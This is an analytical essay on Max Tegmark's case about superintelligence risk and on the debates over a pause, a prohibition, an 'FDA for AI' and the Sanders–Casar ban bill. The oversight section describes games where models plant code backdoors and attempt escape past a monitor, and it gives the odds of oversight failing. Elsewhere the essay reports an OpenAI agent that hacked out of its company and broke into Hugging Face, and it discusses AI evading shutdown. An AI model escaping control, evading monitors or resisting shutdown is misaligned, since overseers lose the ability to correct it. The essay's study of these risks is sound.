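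The premise depends heavily on the word "open-ended". An AI system that has to book a flight by Friday gains almost nothing from owning a power station, and its task ends on Friday. The premise would hardly matter if companies sold only such systems. But customers also want agents that run a business or pursue a research program for months, and more money, computing power and time would help with those goals indefinitely.

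It is less clear that training produces goals at all. Engineers train a language model to predict text and then reward the answers they prefer, which may produce something closer to a large set of habits than a single aim. Today's models are also helpful most of the time. People who expect disaster answer that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, so training can give the systems drives that nobody intended. The AI researcher Nate Soares discussed this concern in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

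Tegmark thinks that arguing over the word "goal" misses the point. He says that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile would take no comfort in hearing that AI can't have goals. He also points to the OpenAI agent that worked on a task for four and a half days and then hacked its way out of the company to finish it. The incident is decent evidence that a trained system will take steps nobody asked for in pursuit of a target. It is much weaker evidence for a goal that carries over from one task to the next, which a machine would probably need to scheme against its makers for months.

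In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark also wrote that growing intelligence might reveal a machine's old goals to be "misguided, meaningless, or even undefined" (quoted in SuperSummary). People often drop their childhood goals as they grow up, and if machines do the same, nobody can be confident that a superintelligence would fight to protect its original goal. Tegmark did not find this reassuring, because friendly goals could change too. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to build a self-improving AI that was certain to keep them, or whether it was possible.

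### Whether control improves along with capability

In a statement for a Senate forum, Tegmark described superintelligence as AI so far beyond people that "by definition" they cannot understand or effectively control it (*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023). This doesn't help the argument, because it assumes that a machine that outperforms everyone must also be uncontrollable, which is the claim critics doubt. He put it better in an interview for The Epoch Times' *Can We Prevent AI Superintelligence From Controlling Us?* (2025), saying that people are much closer to working out how to build such machines than how to control them.

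He used the missile comparison again when the interviewer for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* asked whether people could just pull the plug. Nobody can unplug a missile that is chasing their plane. But a data center stays in place and needs electricity, so the comparison works only for a system that has already copied itself elsewhere or persuaded its operators not to shut it down. Overseers would therefore have to notice the danger before either happened.

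They could use AI to help them notice. Many researchers hope that a trusted, weaker AI can supervise a stronger one, and Tegmark tested the idea with his students at MIT. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them.
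- In Debate, a judge has to pick the correct side after two models have argued for opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides at the end whether it got out.

They scored each model in each role using Elo, the chess rating system. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). A Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. They then compared these scores with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

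The results are more encouraging than Tegmark's public statements suggest. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis, and in Debate and Wargames a stronger Houdini did hardly any better than a weak one. Houdinis benefited more only in Backdoor Code, and even there smarter models mostly got better at writing backdoors that worked, not at hiding them.

Oversight does poorly when the Houdini is far more capable than the Guard. The team estimated the success rate of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If three independent checks each worked 90% of the time, for example, all three would succeed only 73% of the time. With the best number of steps and a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general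 ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Even the Debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time.

These experiments were simple games with the models of early 2025, and their results do not give the odds for a real laboratory. The researchers told the models to act as villains, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. Dr. Anya Sharma, a scientist the narrator invented for the AI to manipulate, appeared in 12% of the Wargames transcripts. Still, the experiments suggest a more careful version of Tegmark's premise. Control can improve with capability, but overseers have to keep the gap between themselves and the next system small, which a company in a hurry may not do.

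Tegmark writes in *Life 3.0* that people made fire safe by trial and error, inventing the extinguisher and the fire department after things had gone wrong, but he argues that this approach stops working once a single accident can outweigh all of a technology's benefits. Hanson doubted that there was a general trend toward needing such caution, and thought that excessive regulation in advance had more or less killed nuclear power. Tegmark told the senators almost the reverse, that lax oversight allowed the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which then shut down new construction for decades.

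### Why companies would build it anyway

Tegmark told The World that he had known the heads of the leading AI companies for years, and that in private they usually call superintelligence inevitable and so dangerous that only they can be trusted to build it. Someone who believes this will race even if he fears the machine might overthrow his own company, because he thinks stopping would leave the work to a less careful rival. The possible benefits are another reason to build it. Tegmark told The Guardian, in remarks quoted by MIT News, that superintelligence under human control "could be the greatest empowerment moment in human history".

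He doesn't accept that the race is inevitable, and gives human cloning as a counterexample. Cloning could have been very profitable, but scientists and the public found it repugnant, and governments eventually banned it. So the premise about competition describes how companies behave under present rules, and he wants to change that behavior. Cloning may be a somewhat favorable example for his case, since a cloned baby takes 20 years to become useful to anyone, whereas an AI company can sell a better model as soon as it is ready.

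### Tegmark's 90%

In 2023 Tegmark cited a survey in which, by his account, half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. Two years later he said he had himself calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, as reported in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He was following the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the odds that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. The paper on oversight calls the probability of losing control of superintelligence the "Compton constant" after him.

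The Guardian didn't print the calculation, and the main text of the paper contains no overall estimate of 90%. Engels and colleagues write there that experts disagree, with guesses ranging from negligible to very high. The 90% figure most likely comes from the games, because oversight failed an estimated 90.0% of the time in Backdoor Code and 90.6% in Wargames. If so, it depends on using those two games rather than Debate, where the failure rate was 48.3%, and on a gap of 400 points that isn't based on a real superintelligence. With a larger gap, the same curves would give a higher failure rate.

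The estimate is also conditional on somebody building superintelligence. To reach 90% from the premises about subgoals and control alone, each would have to be about 95% likely, since 0.95 × 0.95 is roughly 0.90. That is too confident, given how little anyone knows about whether training produces lasting goals.

The speaker in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) pointed out that physicists at Los Alamos could trust their answer because simple, fairly well-understood laws govern nuclear reactions. Nobody has such laws for minds. Even Compton's number is uncertain. The newspaper gives it as slightly less than one in three million, while Tegmark and his students give less than 3 in 100,000, about 90 times as high, and call the story apocryphal. Tegmark's demand that AI companies calculate and defend their own figures is reasonable whether or not his figure is sound.

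The same paper has a more useful idea, the "control half-life". If companies run the same risk p of permanently losing control at regular intervals, the chance of still having control after n rounds is (1 − p)^n. With a 10% risk each time, it falls below half after seven rounds, and with a 1% risk, after 69 rounds. A risk that sounds tolerable once may therefore be intolerable when repeated, although the formula assumes that nobody gets better at avoiding it.

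### Horses, ants and a new species

In October 2026 Tegmark told the science popularizer Brian Keating that superintelligence would be more like a new species than a tool. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) summarizes the interview. In his view, a species is essentially something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and AI can do both. His book *Life 3.0* defines life similarly, in a passage excerpted in Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, because he wanted a definition that wouldn't rule out machines or extraterrestrials. The book calls bacteria Life 1.0, because they can't learn during their lifetimes, and humans Life 2.0, because they can, as he explained in Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*. The third stage, Life 3.0, could also redesign its hardware.

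Tegmark fears that humans with no say over superintelligent robots would begin to annoy them. People keep horses that they like or find useful, but they kill ants that get in the way. He imagines robots that decide to cover California with data centers. If residents tried to stop the robots from tearing down houses, the robots might see them as an obstacle and justify any response as self-defense.

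The analogy adds the important premise that robots could clear land, build factories and make more robots. A machine that depends on people to run its power stations and chip factories has a reason to keep them alive, but these robots would not. The argument also no longer needs the single dominant AI of *Life 3.0*, which Hanson had criticized because Tegmark gave no good reason why one AI should pull ahead of all the others. Billions of machines that share what they learn almost instantly could push people aside without any one of them dominating the rest.

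But the comparisons with horses and ants are no evidence that people will lose control, because they assume it has already happened. To support that assumption, Tegmark points to zoos, where the smarter species is never the one in the cages. However, tigers didn't design or train humans, whereas people design and train AI systems and can test them before releasing them. Evolution also shaped wild animals to survive and compete, while companies select AI systems for being useful to customers, which is closer to how people bred horses. Tegmark could correctly reply that selecting for usefulness doesn't guarantee obedience, but that reply depends on the premises about goals and control, and the zoo comparison adds no support for them. Humans also needed roughly a million years to take over, as Hanson noted on Overcoming Bias.

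### Extinction, disempowerment and obsolescence

Tegmark worries about human extinction, disempowerment and economic obsolescence. Disempowerment would leave people alive, perhaps even comfortable, but unable to decide their own future. Under economic obsolescence, machines would do all the work that anyone would pay for, which could happen while people still control the machines. Only extinction and a permanent, drastic form of disempowerment are existential risks.

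Tegmark told The World that he wants his two-year-old son to have a meaningful future, and that escaping extinction wouldn't be enough if the boy grew up to be economically obsolete. He thinks this worry explains why such a mixed group signed the 2025 call for a prohibition. The worry doesn't depend on the premises about subgoals and control, because even perfectly obedient machines could make people obsolete if the machines were good and cheap enough.

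*Life 3.0* also considers Minsky's hope that machines will be our children. Tegmark found a future in which AI systems succeed us as descendants remarkably similar to one in which they conquer us. The only difference he saw was in how they treat the last humans. He asked how anyone could be sure that the affectionate robot children weren't just pretending. Hanson replied that his own children had never given him any such assurance. That is a fair answer to someone who demands a guarantee about the distant future. It is less comforting for people alive today, because human children usually take over after their parents have grown old, and AI systems might do so sooner.

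## Pause and prohibition as policy demands

Tegmark wants to stop the race to superintelligence to prevent a loss of control, and he and the Future of Life Institute have made three different demands. In March 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence that would stay in force until stated conditions were met. Tegmark also wants an "FDA for AI", named after the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. People often treat the three as a single demand, though someone could easily support one and oppose the other two.

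### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't quickly agree to pause. The signers wanted companies and outside experts to spend the time writing shared rules that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

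The letter asks for a pause of at least six months, but it doesn't say what should happen if the rules aren't ready by then, or how to measure whether one system is more powerful than another. These gaps would have mattered if anyone had tried to carry out the letter's proposal, but no pause followed, and the companies went on to train far more powerful models.

The letter got enormous attention, which may not have helped its cause. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, regrets having welcomed it, although he thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He thinks opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who warns about future AI, including people who never wanted a pause. He prefers a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit, published in May 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed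 that one-sentence statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but didn't ask them to stop anything.

### The conditional prohibition

The 2025 statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban has no end date, and the Future of Life Institute wants it lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Companies could keep improving ordinary AI, at least until they came close to superintelligence.

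Stuart Russell, who signed, told Hardin that this was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition about science well, but the condition about public support has nothing to do with safety. Even if researchers proved that they could control a superintelligence, the ban would stand until the public wanted one. Someone who fears that machines will make people obsolete has a much stronger reason to ask for this condition than someone who fears only extinction.

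The signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The institute's website now shows 134,015 signatures.

The institute sponsored a poll of Americans and released it with the statement. According to Hardin, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The press release doesn't include the questions, and their exact wording matters. Futurism's *Steves Unite* describes the 64% as people who wanted to wait until someone could prove superintelligence "safe or controllable". Proof is harder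 to get than scientific agreement, but requiring superintelligence to be either safe or controllable is a weaker condition than requiring both.

Tegmark claimed, based on the 5%, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. If the 64% and the 5% answered the same question, almost a third of respondents chose neither option, and his 95% includes all of them. The poll is decent evidence that few Americans like the status quo, but weaker evidence that the public would support a particular law, because people might well answer differently after hearing about a ban's possible downsides.

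### An "FDA for AI"

The institute had already moved toward regulation in October 2023, when it and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter on licensing AI. Tegmark described his own version in a late 2025 debate on The Cognitive Revolution, *Superintelligence: To Ban or Not to Ban?* He debated Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

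Under Tegmark's proposal, the regulator would sort AI systems into classes by the harm they could plausibly do. Requirements would be very light for a program that translates English into Japanese and heavy for one that designs DNA. The developer would then measure the benefits and harms and make a quantitative case for the product. Independent experts with no money at stake would decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Tegmark expects that most AI tools would pass and that the race to superintelligence would slow down, because nobody could yet make a convincing case that superintelligence is safe. He would happily start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

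Tegmark's favorite example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He told Ball that it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, which is badly wrong. It harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The true story supports Tegmark's argument much better, because Kelsey didn't know that the drug caused birth defects when she first refused it. She could refuse it because the manufacturer had to show that it was safe.

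A rule that applied only to released products would still leave a large gap. It wouldn't have stopped the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because that agent was an internal experiment. A superintelligent system could also escape before anyone applied for permission to sell it. Tegmark could close this gap by copying more of the FDA's rules, which also require a drug company to get permission before it tests a new drug on people. He has separately asked for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own more capable successor. Either rule would put inspectors inside laboratories, a much bigger step than checking finished products.

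### From open letters to a bill

Tegmark's demands moved closer to legislation during 2026. In February, after the AI company Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the Department of War over military uses of its models, he argued that safety "must not be at the mercy of a company’s internal policy" and that lawmakers should write the limits into law (Future of Life Institute, *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum*, 2026).

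In March the institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration with conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The declaration contrasts a future in which AI replaces people and concentrates power with one in which trustworthy AI makes people more capable. An economist worried about wages could agree with most of it without thinking about extinction. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff drafted a moratorium on new AI data centers, quoting both the pause letter and the statement on superintelligence among their reasons (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

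In July more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. The signers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but they did not say that anyone should use the tools yet. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that he had read nearly all their comments, and that many signers expected to lose control of AI in about two years.

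Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. Their announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that lawmakers in Britain were pursuing a similar ban. On September 15 Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington, and senators from both parties attended a briefing on AI that month. Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally getting through to Washington, according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026).

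The bill, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on September 23, contains a version of all three demands. Its ban on superintelligence would be permanent. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, however long that took. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

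A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It had not become law by early December 2026. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which should improve its chances of a hearing, though President Trump has resisted stricter oversight and could veto it. Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

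### Which MIT professors signed, and what that proves

The table lists MIT professors who signed the main texts. It may well be incomplete, because some of the texts have tens of thousands of signatories.

| Text | MIT professors who signed |
|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Max Tegmark (physics), Daron Acemoglu (economics), Phillip Isola (computer vision) |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek (physics), Daron Acemoglu |
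| "We Must Act Now", July 2026 | Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson (economics) |

Lex Fridman, a research scientist at MIT but not a professor, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. The prominent signers of the pause letter include Alan Winfield, a roboticist from Bristol, but no roboticists from MIT, and Brooks is not among them.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson all signed the 2026 text, according to MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It calls for institutions and incentives that steer AI toward complementing people, but not for a pause or a ban. Acemoglu is therefore the only one of the three known to have signed a call for either, and he has signed two.

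For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Most respondents had wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed despite disagreeing with "almost every line", and another signer hadn't read the whole letter.

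Isola told the students that he worried most about countries using AI as a weapon. He blamed competition for the speed of development, and would have felt more comfortable if AI were developed only in research. His worry about an arms race is very different from Tegmark's worry about machines that nobody can control.

The study was a class project, and only about a quarter of the people contacted contributed, so its proportions may not hold for all signers. It does show that someone can sign a letter while rejecting much of it. A signature shows that a person was willing to support a text publicly on a certain date, but not why, or how likely that person thinks a catastrophe is.

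Acemoglu's signatures are probably better evidence of his views than most people's are of theirs, because he seems to read statements before signing them. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he explained that he couldn't have signed the first version of "We Must Act Now" and that he helped revise it. He wholeheartedly agreed with the ending, about steering AI to complement people. Refusing to sign is just as hard to interpret as signing. Andrew McAfee of MIT Sloan is a close friend of one of the organizers and thinks the subject is obviously important, but he declined to sign and published an edited version instead, as he explained in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* in his newsletter, geekway.

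### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Ball told Tegmark that a ban needs a legal definition, and that any workable definition would probably also cover things people want. As an example, he described a model that had solved the great open problems in mathematics, sped up science, and become better than anyone at law and programming. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 and thought it might be quite safe. He argued that lawmakers who couldn't tell it from a dangerous one would ban whichever version of GPT they found too frightening.

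Tegmark replied that the law needn't mention superintelligence. It could list the harms society won't accept and require companies to show that their systems don't cause them. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system, not a ban. At the end he complained, correctly, that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement they were there to discuss. Someone can think the FDA proposal is sensible and still think the institute was wrong to call for a prohibition.

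Tegmark defended the statement's vagueness as deliberate. He wanted to create political will first and leave the drafting to experts. In an earlier exchange that thezvi recounts, he noted that people wanted to ban child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement. An inspector can look up a child's date of birth, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system could outperform all humans.

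The Sanders–Casar bill suggests that Ball was right to worry about the drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The institute's definition requires AI to beat all humans by a wide margin at essentially everything. Under the bill, a system might only have to equal people at many things, and the summary doesn't specify which people or how many things. Anthropic's model Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the best existing models qualify. The bill's other test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to what Tegmark fears but much harder to check before it is too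 late.

### Whether the conditions could ever be met

Ball argued that nobody can prove a negative and that regulators don't usually ask for it. The Federal Aviation Administration sets specific, checkable requirements, such as a standard for the metal in a turbine blade, rather than making a manufacturer prove that a plane will never crash. Ball couldn't see what the equivalent would be for a machine that does nearly everything.

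Tegmark answered that safety cases should contain numbers. He said a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. This answers the complaint about proof well, because the rule accepts some risk. With about 400 reactors in operation, it would allow one meltdown worldwide every 25 years on average. But people can recover from a meltdown, so the limit for a machine that might end humanity would have to be far stricter. Engineers can also base a reactor calculation on known physics and on records of how often pumps and valves fail, while nobody has such records for superintelligence.

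The statement also leaves open who would decide that scientists agree and how much public support counts as "strong". A reader of thezvi's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met both conditions. Few probably did before people started using them, but this objection matters less to someone who thinks one failure could be irreversible. Tegmark said he would be fine with waiting 20 years for superintelligence, since people could use AI tools to cure diseases in the meantime.

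Ball had written in the earlier exchange that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the words "until proven safe" because he didn't see how researchers could establish safety without building at least large parts of a superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill avoids that problem by banning superintelligence permanently. Tegmark would presumably find a permanent ban easier to accept than Ball would.

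### Whether a ban would concentrate power

If researchers have to build parts of a superintelligence to test it, somebody needs an exemption from the ban. Ball feared that the exempt group would become a monopoly, perhaps a cartel run by governments. He most feared a society in which a small group controls AI, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little power over their own lives. He thought licensing would make such a society considerably more likely.

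He also expected the regulator's job to grow. An agency set up to stop a machine takeover might soon have to consider unemployment, and unions or established companies could then use it to block useful products. Tegmark accepted that such decisions could get very political, so he suggested starting with a single narrow requirement.

Supporters of a ban also worry about concentrated power, and they think letting companies build superintelligence would concentrate it most. Tegmark said that signers such as Sanders feared a world in which everyone depended on handouts from a few people in San Francisco. Ball's worry is still a good reason to be careful about exemptions. Researchers can reduce the need for them by studying weaker systems, as Tegmark's students did with their oversight games, but the results may not hold for much stronger systems. So a strict ban makes it harder to find out whether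 superintelligence would be safe, and a looser one gives some group a head start in building it.

### Whether rivals would keep to it

Ball doubted countries would agree to a ban, and thought the United States would give up a great deal by slowing down alone. But he didn't treat a Chinese victory as the worst outcome, and admitted he wasn't sure what losing the race would mean.

Tegmark said that people confuse two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with powerful tools it controls. The other is to release a superintelligence that nobody controls, which he called a "suicide race". He expected China to compete hard in the first and stay out of the second. As evidence, he repeated Elon Musk's story of telling Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country instead of the Communist Party. Tegmark said that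 China issued its first AI regulations within about a month, but it had regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022, and a secondhand story would be weak evidence anyway. The head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese laboratory, signed the 2025 statement, which is slightly better evidence that avoiding superintelligence has support there.

Tegmark is probably right that the Chinese government would never knowingly build something that could overthrow it. But it might build such a thing by mistake, if its engineers were too confident that they could control it. It might also continue development because it suspected that the Americans were continuing in secret. A treaty would need inspections to deal with either problem, and even governments with a shared interest in survival would still have to work out how to inspect data centers.

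### What would change Ball's mind

The debate's host, Liron Shapira, thought the two men's policies followed from how likely they considered a catastrophe. Ball put the chance at about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot and didn't take the concept seriously. Tegmark put it at over 90% if companies could keep releasing AI without anything like an FDA. He also told Ball that oversight had failed 92% of the time in his team's most optimistic scenario, but the published paper gives about half that rate for the Debate game.

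The probability of catastrophe doesn't by itself determine whether a ban is justified. A 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which could still justify fairly expensive precautions. Ball also thinks regulation does a lot of harm, including by delaying or preventing medical discoveries. Even if he thought the risk was much higher, he might prefer some other policy to a ban.

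Ball has changed his mind about AI regulation before. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks, because he wasn't convinced that the next models would help anyone make a biological weapon. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step, and he could see how a system like it might contribute to a pandemic. The following year, he supported SB 53, a narrower California bill. He would also support tests for dangerous behavior if enough credible experts agreed on them, and he thought companies would probably run them without a law.

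Ball generally prefers to let courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and to write rules as experience accumulates. But he conceded that this approach fails for the worst disasters. If an AI model caused a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most of the victims without compensation. Ball wants to see how a model's abilities would lead to extinction before he supports a law to prevent it, but Tegmark thinks it may be too late to pass one by the time anyone can show him that.

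## Seven errors in predicting AI

Brooks thinks that people who fear superintelligence misjudge how technology develops. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) lists seven habits of thought that he blames for bad forecasts. MIT Technology Review printed a version a month later. In a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make* (2017), he included AI that "has values different from ours and might try to destroy us" among the things he said would not happen.

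That is a confident claim about the world, but the seven errors are mostly about forecasters, and a forecaster can reason badly and still be right. An essay on why physicists exaggerate would not have settled whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The Los Alamos physicists who worried about this settled it by doing the analysis, as Idle Words recounts.

### What Brooks denies

Brooks sorted the forecasts he disliked into four kinds. The mildest is that people will build AGI. He thinks this is possible in principle, and wrote that he would never have gone into AI otherwise, but he expects it to take far longer than most pundits say. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, he also suggested that humans may lack the intelligence needed to build an AI at their own level, as other animals surely do.

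Another forecast is the Singularity, the idea that AI will become better than people at AI research and then improve itself so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Brooks compared belief in it to a religion. The remaining two are that very capable machines will have values that don't match ours, and that machines will actively hate us. Brooks called the second "even wronger" than the first.

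Brooks's main argument about values concerns a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paper clips converts everything it can reach into paper clips. He thinks no such program could exist, because it would have to be smart enough to subvert human society and yet fail to understand the trouble it was causing. This argument works against a machine that doesn't know what people want, but not against one that knows and pursues its target anyway, as a con man understands his victims and still cheats them.

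He also dismissed the hope of proving mathematically that an AI system shares human goals. He wrote that large teams can't even prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers, and that people lived with horses for thousands of years without any theorems about them. But horses, though stronger than people, are not smarter, and someone worried about control could cite the difficulty of proving a 1,000-line program safe as a reason to worry more.

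In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* (August 2017), Brooks wrote that no AI would have any internal understanding of benevolence or malevolence "in the next few decades". He complained of "scare mongering" and of misguided academics, including "physicists and cosmologists", though he didn't name Tegmark. He opposed regulating research to prevent imagined dangers, and thought people should worry about other people using AI for bad ends. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), he said he wanted to stop people "worrying about imminent super intelligent AI", and told journalists not to come back to him in ten years asking where the promised AGI was.

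### Amara's law and Newton's iPhone

The futurist Roy Amara observed that people tend to overestimate a technology's short-run effect and underestimate its long-run effect. Brooks uses GPS as an example. The American military began launching the satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely, and first used them for this in the 1991 Gulf War. It nearly canceled the program repeatedly. Today GPS helps synchronize the electrical grid, guides aircraft, and records which side of the street Brooks ran on.

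People tend to overestimate AI in the short run, as they did in the 1960s and the 1980s, which is a reason to distrust anyone who says superintelligence will come soon. This tendency has no bearing on whether superintelligence is possible, controllable or catastrophic. The other half of Amara's law, that people underestimate technology in the long run, even helps Tegmark, because someone who expects AI to end humanity in 2070 could cite it. Brooks accepts that people most likely underestimate AI in the long run, and says the question is how long the long run is.

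The law also doesn't define when the short run ends. The answer depends on whether we count from the 1950s, when AI research got its name; from 2012, when deep learning (the method behind most recent AI) took off; or from about ten years after that, when chatbots became popular.

The second error Brooks describes is imagining magic. He pictures someone handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton in a Cambridge chapel. It plays church music and shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton couldn't explain how it worked, so he wouldn't know its limits. He might suppose that it could turn lead into gold, and wouldn't guess that it needed recharging. Brooks thinks people talk about future AI in the same way. When he questions its powers, they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, which no evidence could refute.

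This is a fair complaint against anyone who says a superintelligence could escape from any confinement. It should lower confidence that AI would be hard to control and that losing control would be catastrophic, but it doesn't show that either claim is false. A person who doesn't know a machine's limits can underestimate them as well as overestimate them. In Brooks's example, Newton probably wouldn't have guessed that the phone let him talk to people anywhere in the world. An escape also doesn't require magic, since people already hack and deceive one another.

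### From performance to competence

People constantly judge one another's general competence from a single performance, and it usually works. A stranger who gives clear directions, for example, probably also knows how to pay on the bus. Brooks thought that the same inference about machines went "very, very wrong". In 2017 a program could correctly label a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park. Brooks pointed out that a person who could do this would also know roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee, whether a three-month-old can play, and whether a Frisbee is edible. The program didn't know any of this, because it could only label pictures.

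Brooks's examples are now out of date. A current language model that accepts images can answer all his questions about Frisbees. He also wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming course, but language models now write and repair much longer programs. Brooks said people shouldn't assume that machines were broad, and he didn't claim they would stay narrow forever. Still, anyone who used the Frisbee program to predict the next ten years would have been badly wrong.

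Brooks has kept applying the warning to language models. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), he wrote that human language lures people in, and blamed the hype about chatbots on this error and on imagining magic. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* reports that he considers the models masterful bullshitters in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, needn't think he knows the truth. Fluent prose is a poor guide to whether the content is right, even for a model that gets most things right.

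The original warning applies better to robots. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that the most advanced robots could perform complex tasks they had seen before but were highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). This may be changing too, since a model from the startup Physical Intelligence nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it hadn't trained on.

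Inferring competence from performance affects predictions about whether people can build superintelligence and how soon. The warning against this inference is a reason to ask for broader tests, but once people have run them, the results matter more.

Brooks didn't pursue the warning's implications for safety. If performance at one task is a poor guide to a machine's competence at others, a mistake in arithmetic doesn't show that a model is bad at breaking into computers. Nor can a company that has watched a model behave well in a thousand tests conclude that it will behave well in a new situation. Anyone persuaded by the Frisbee example therefore has reason to be less confident that people can control AI.

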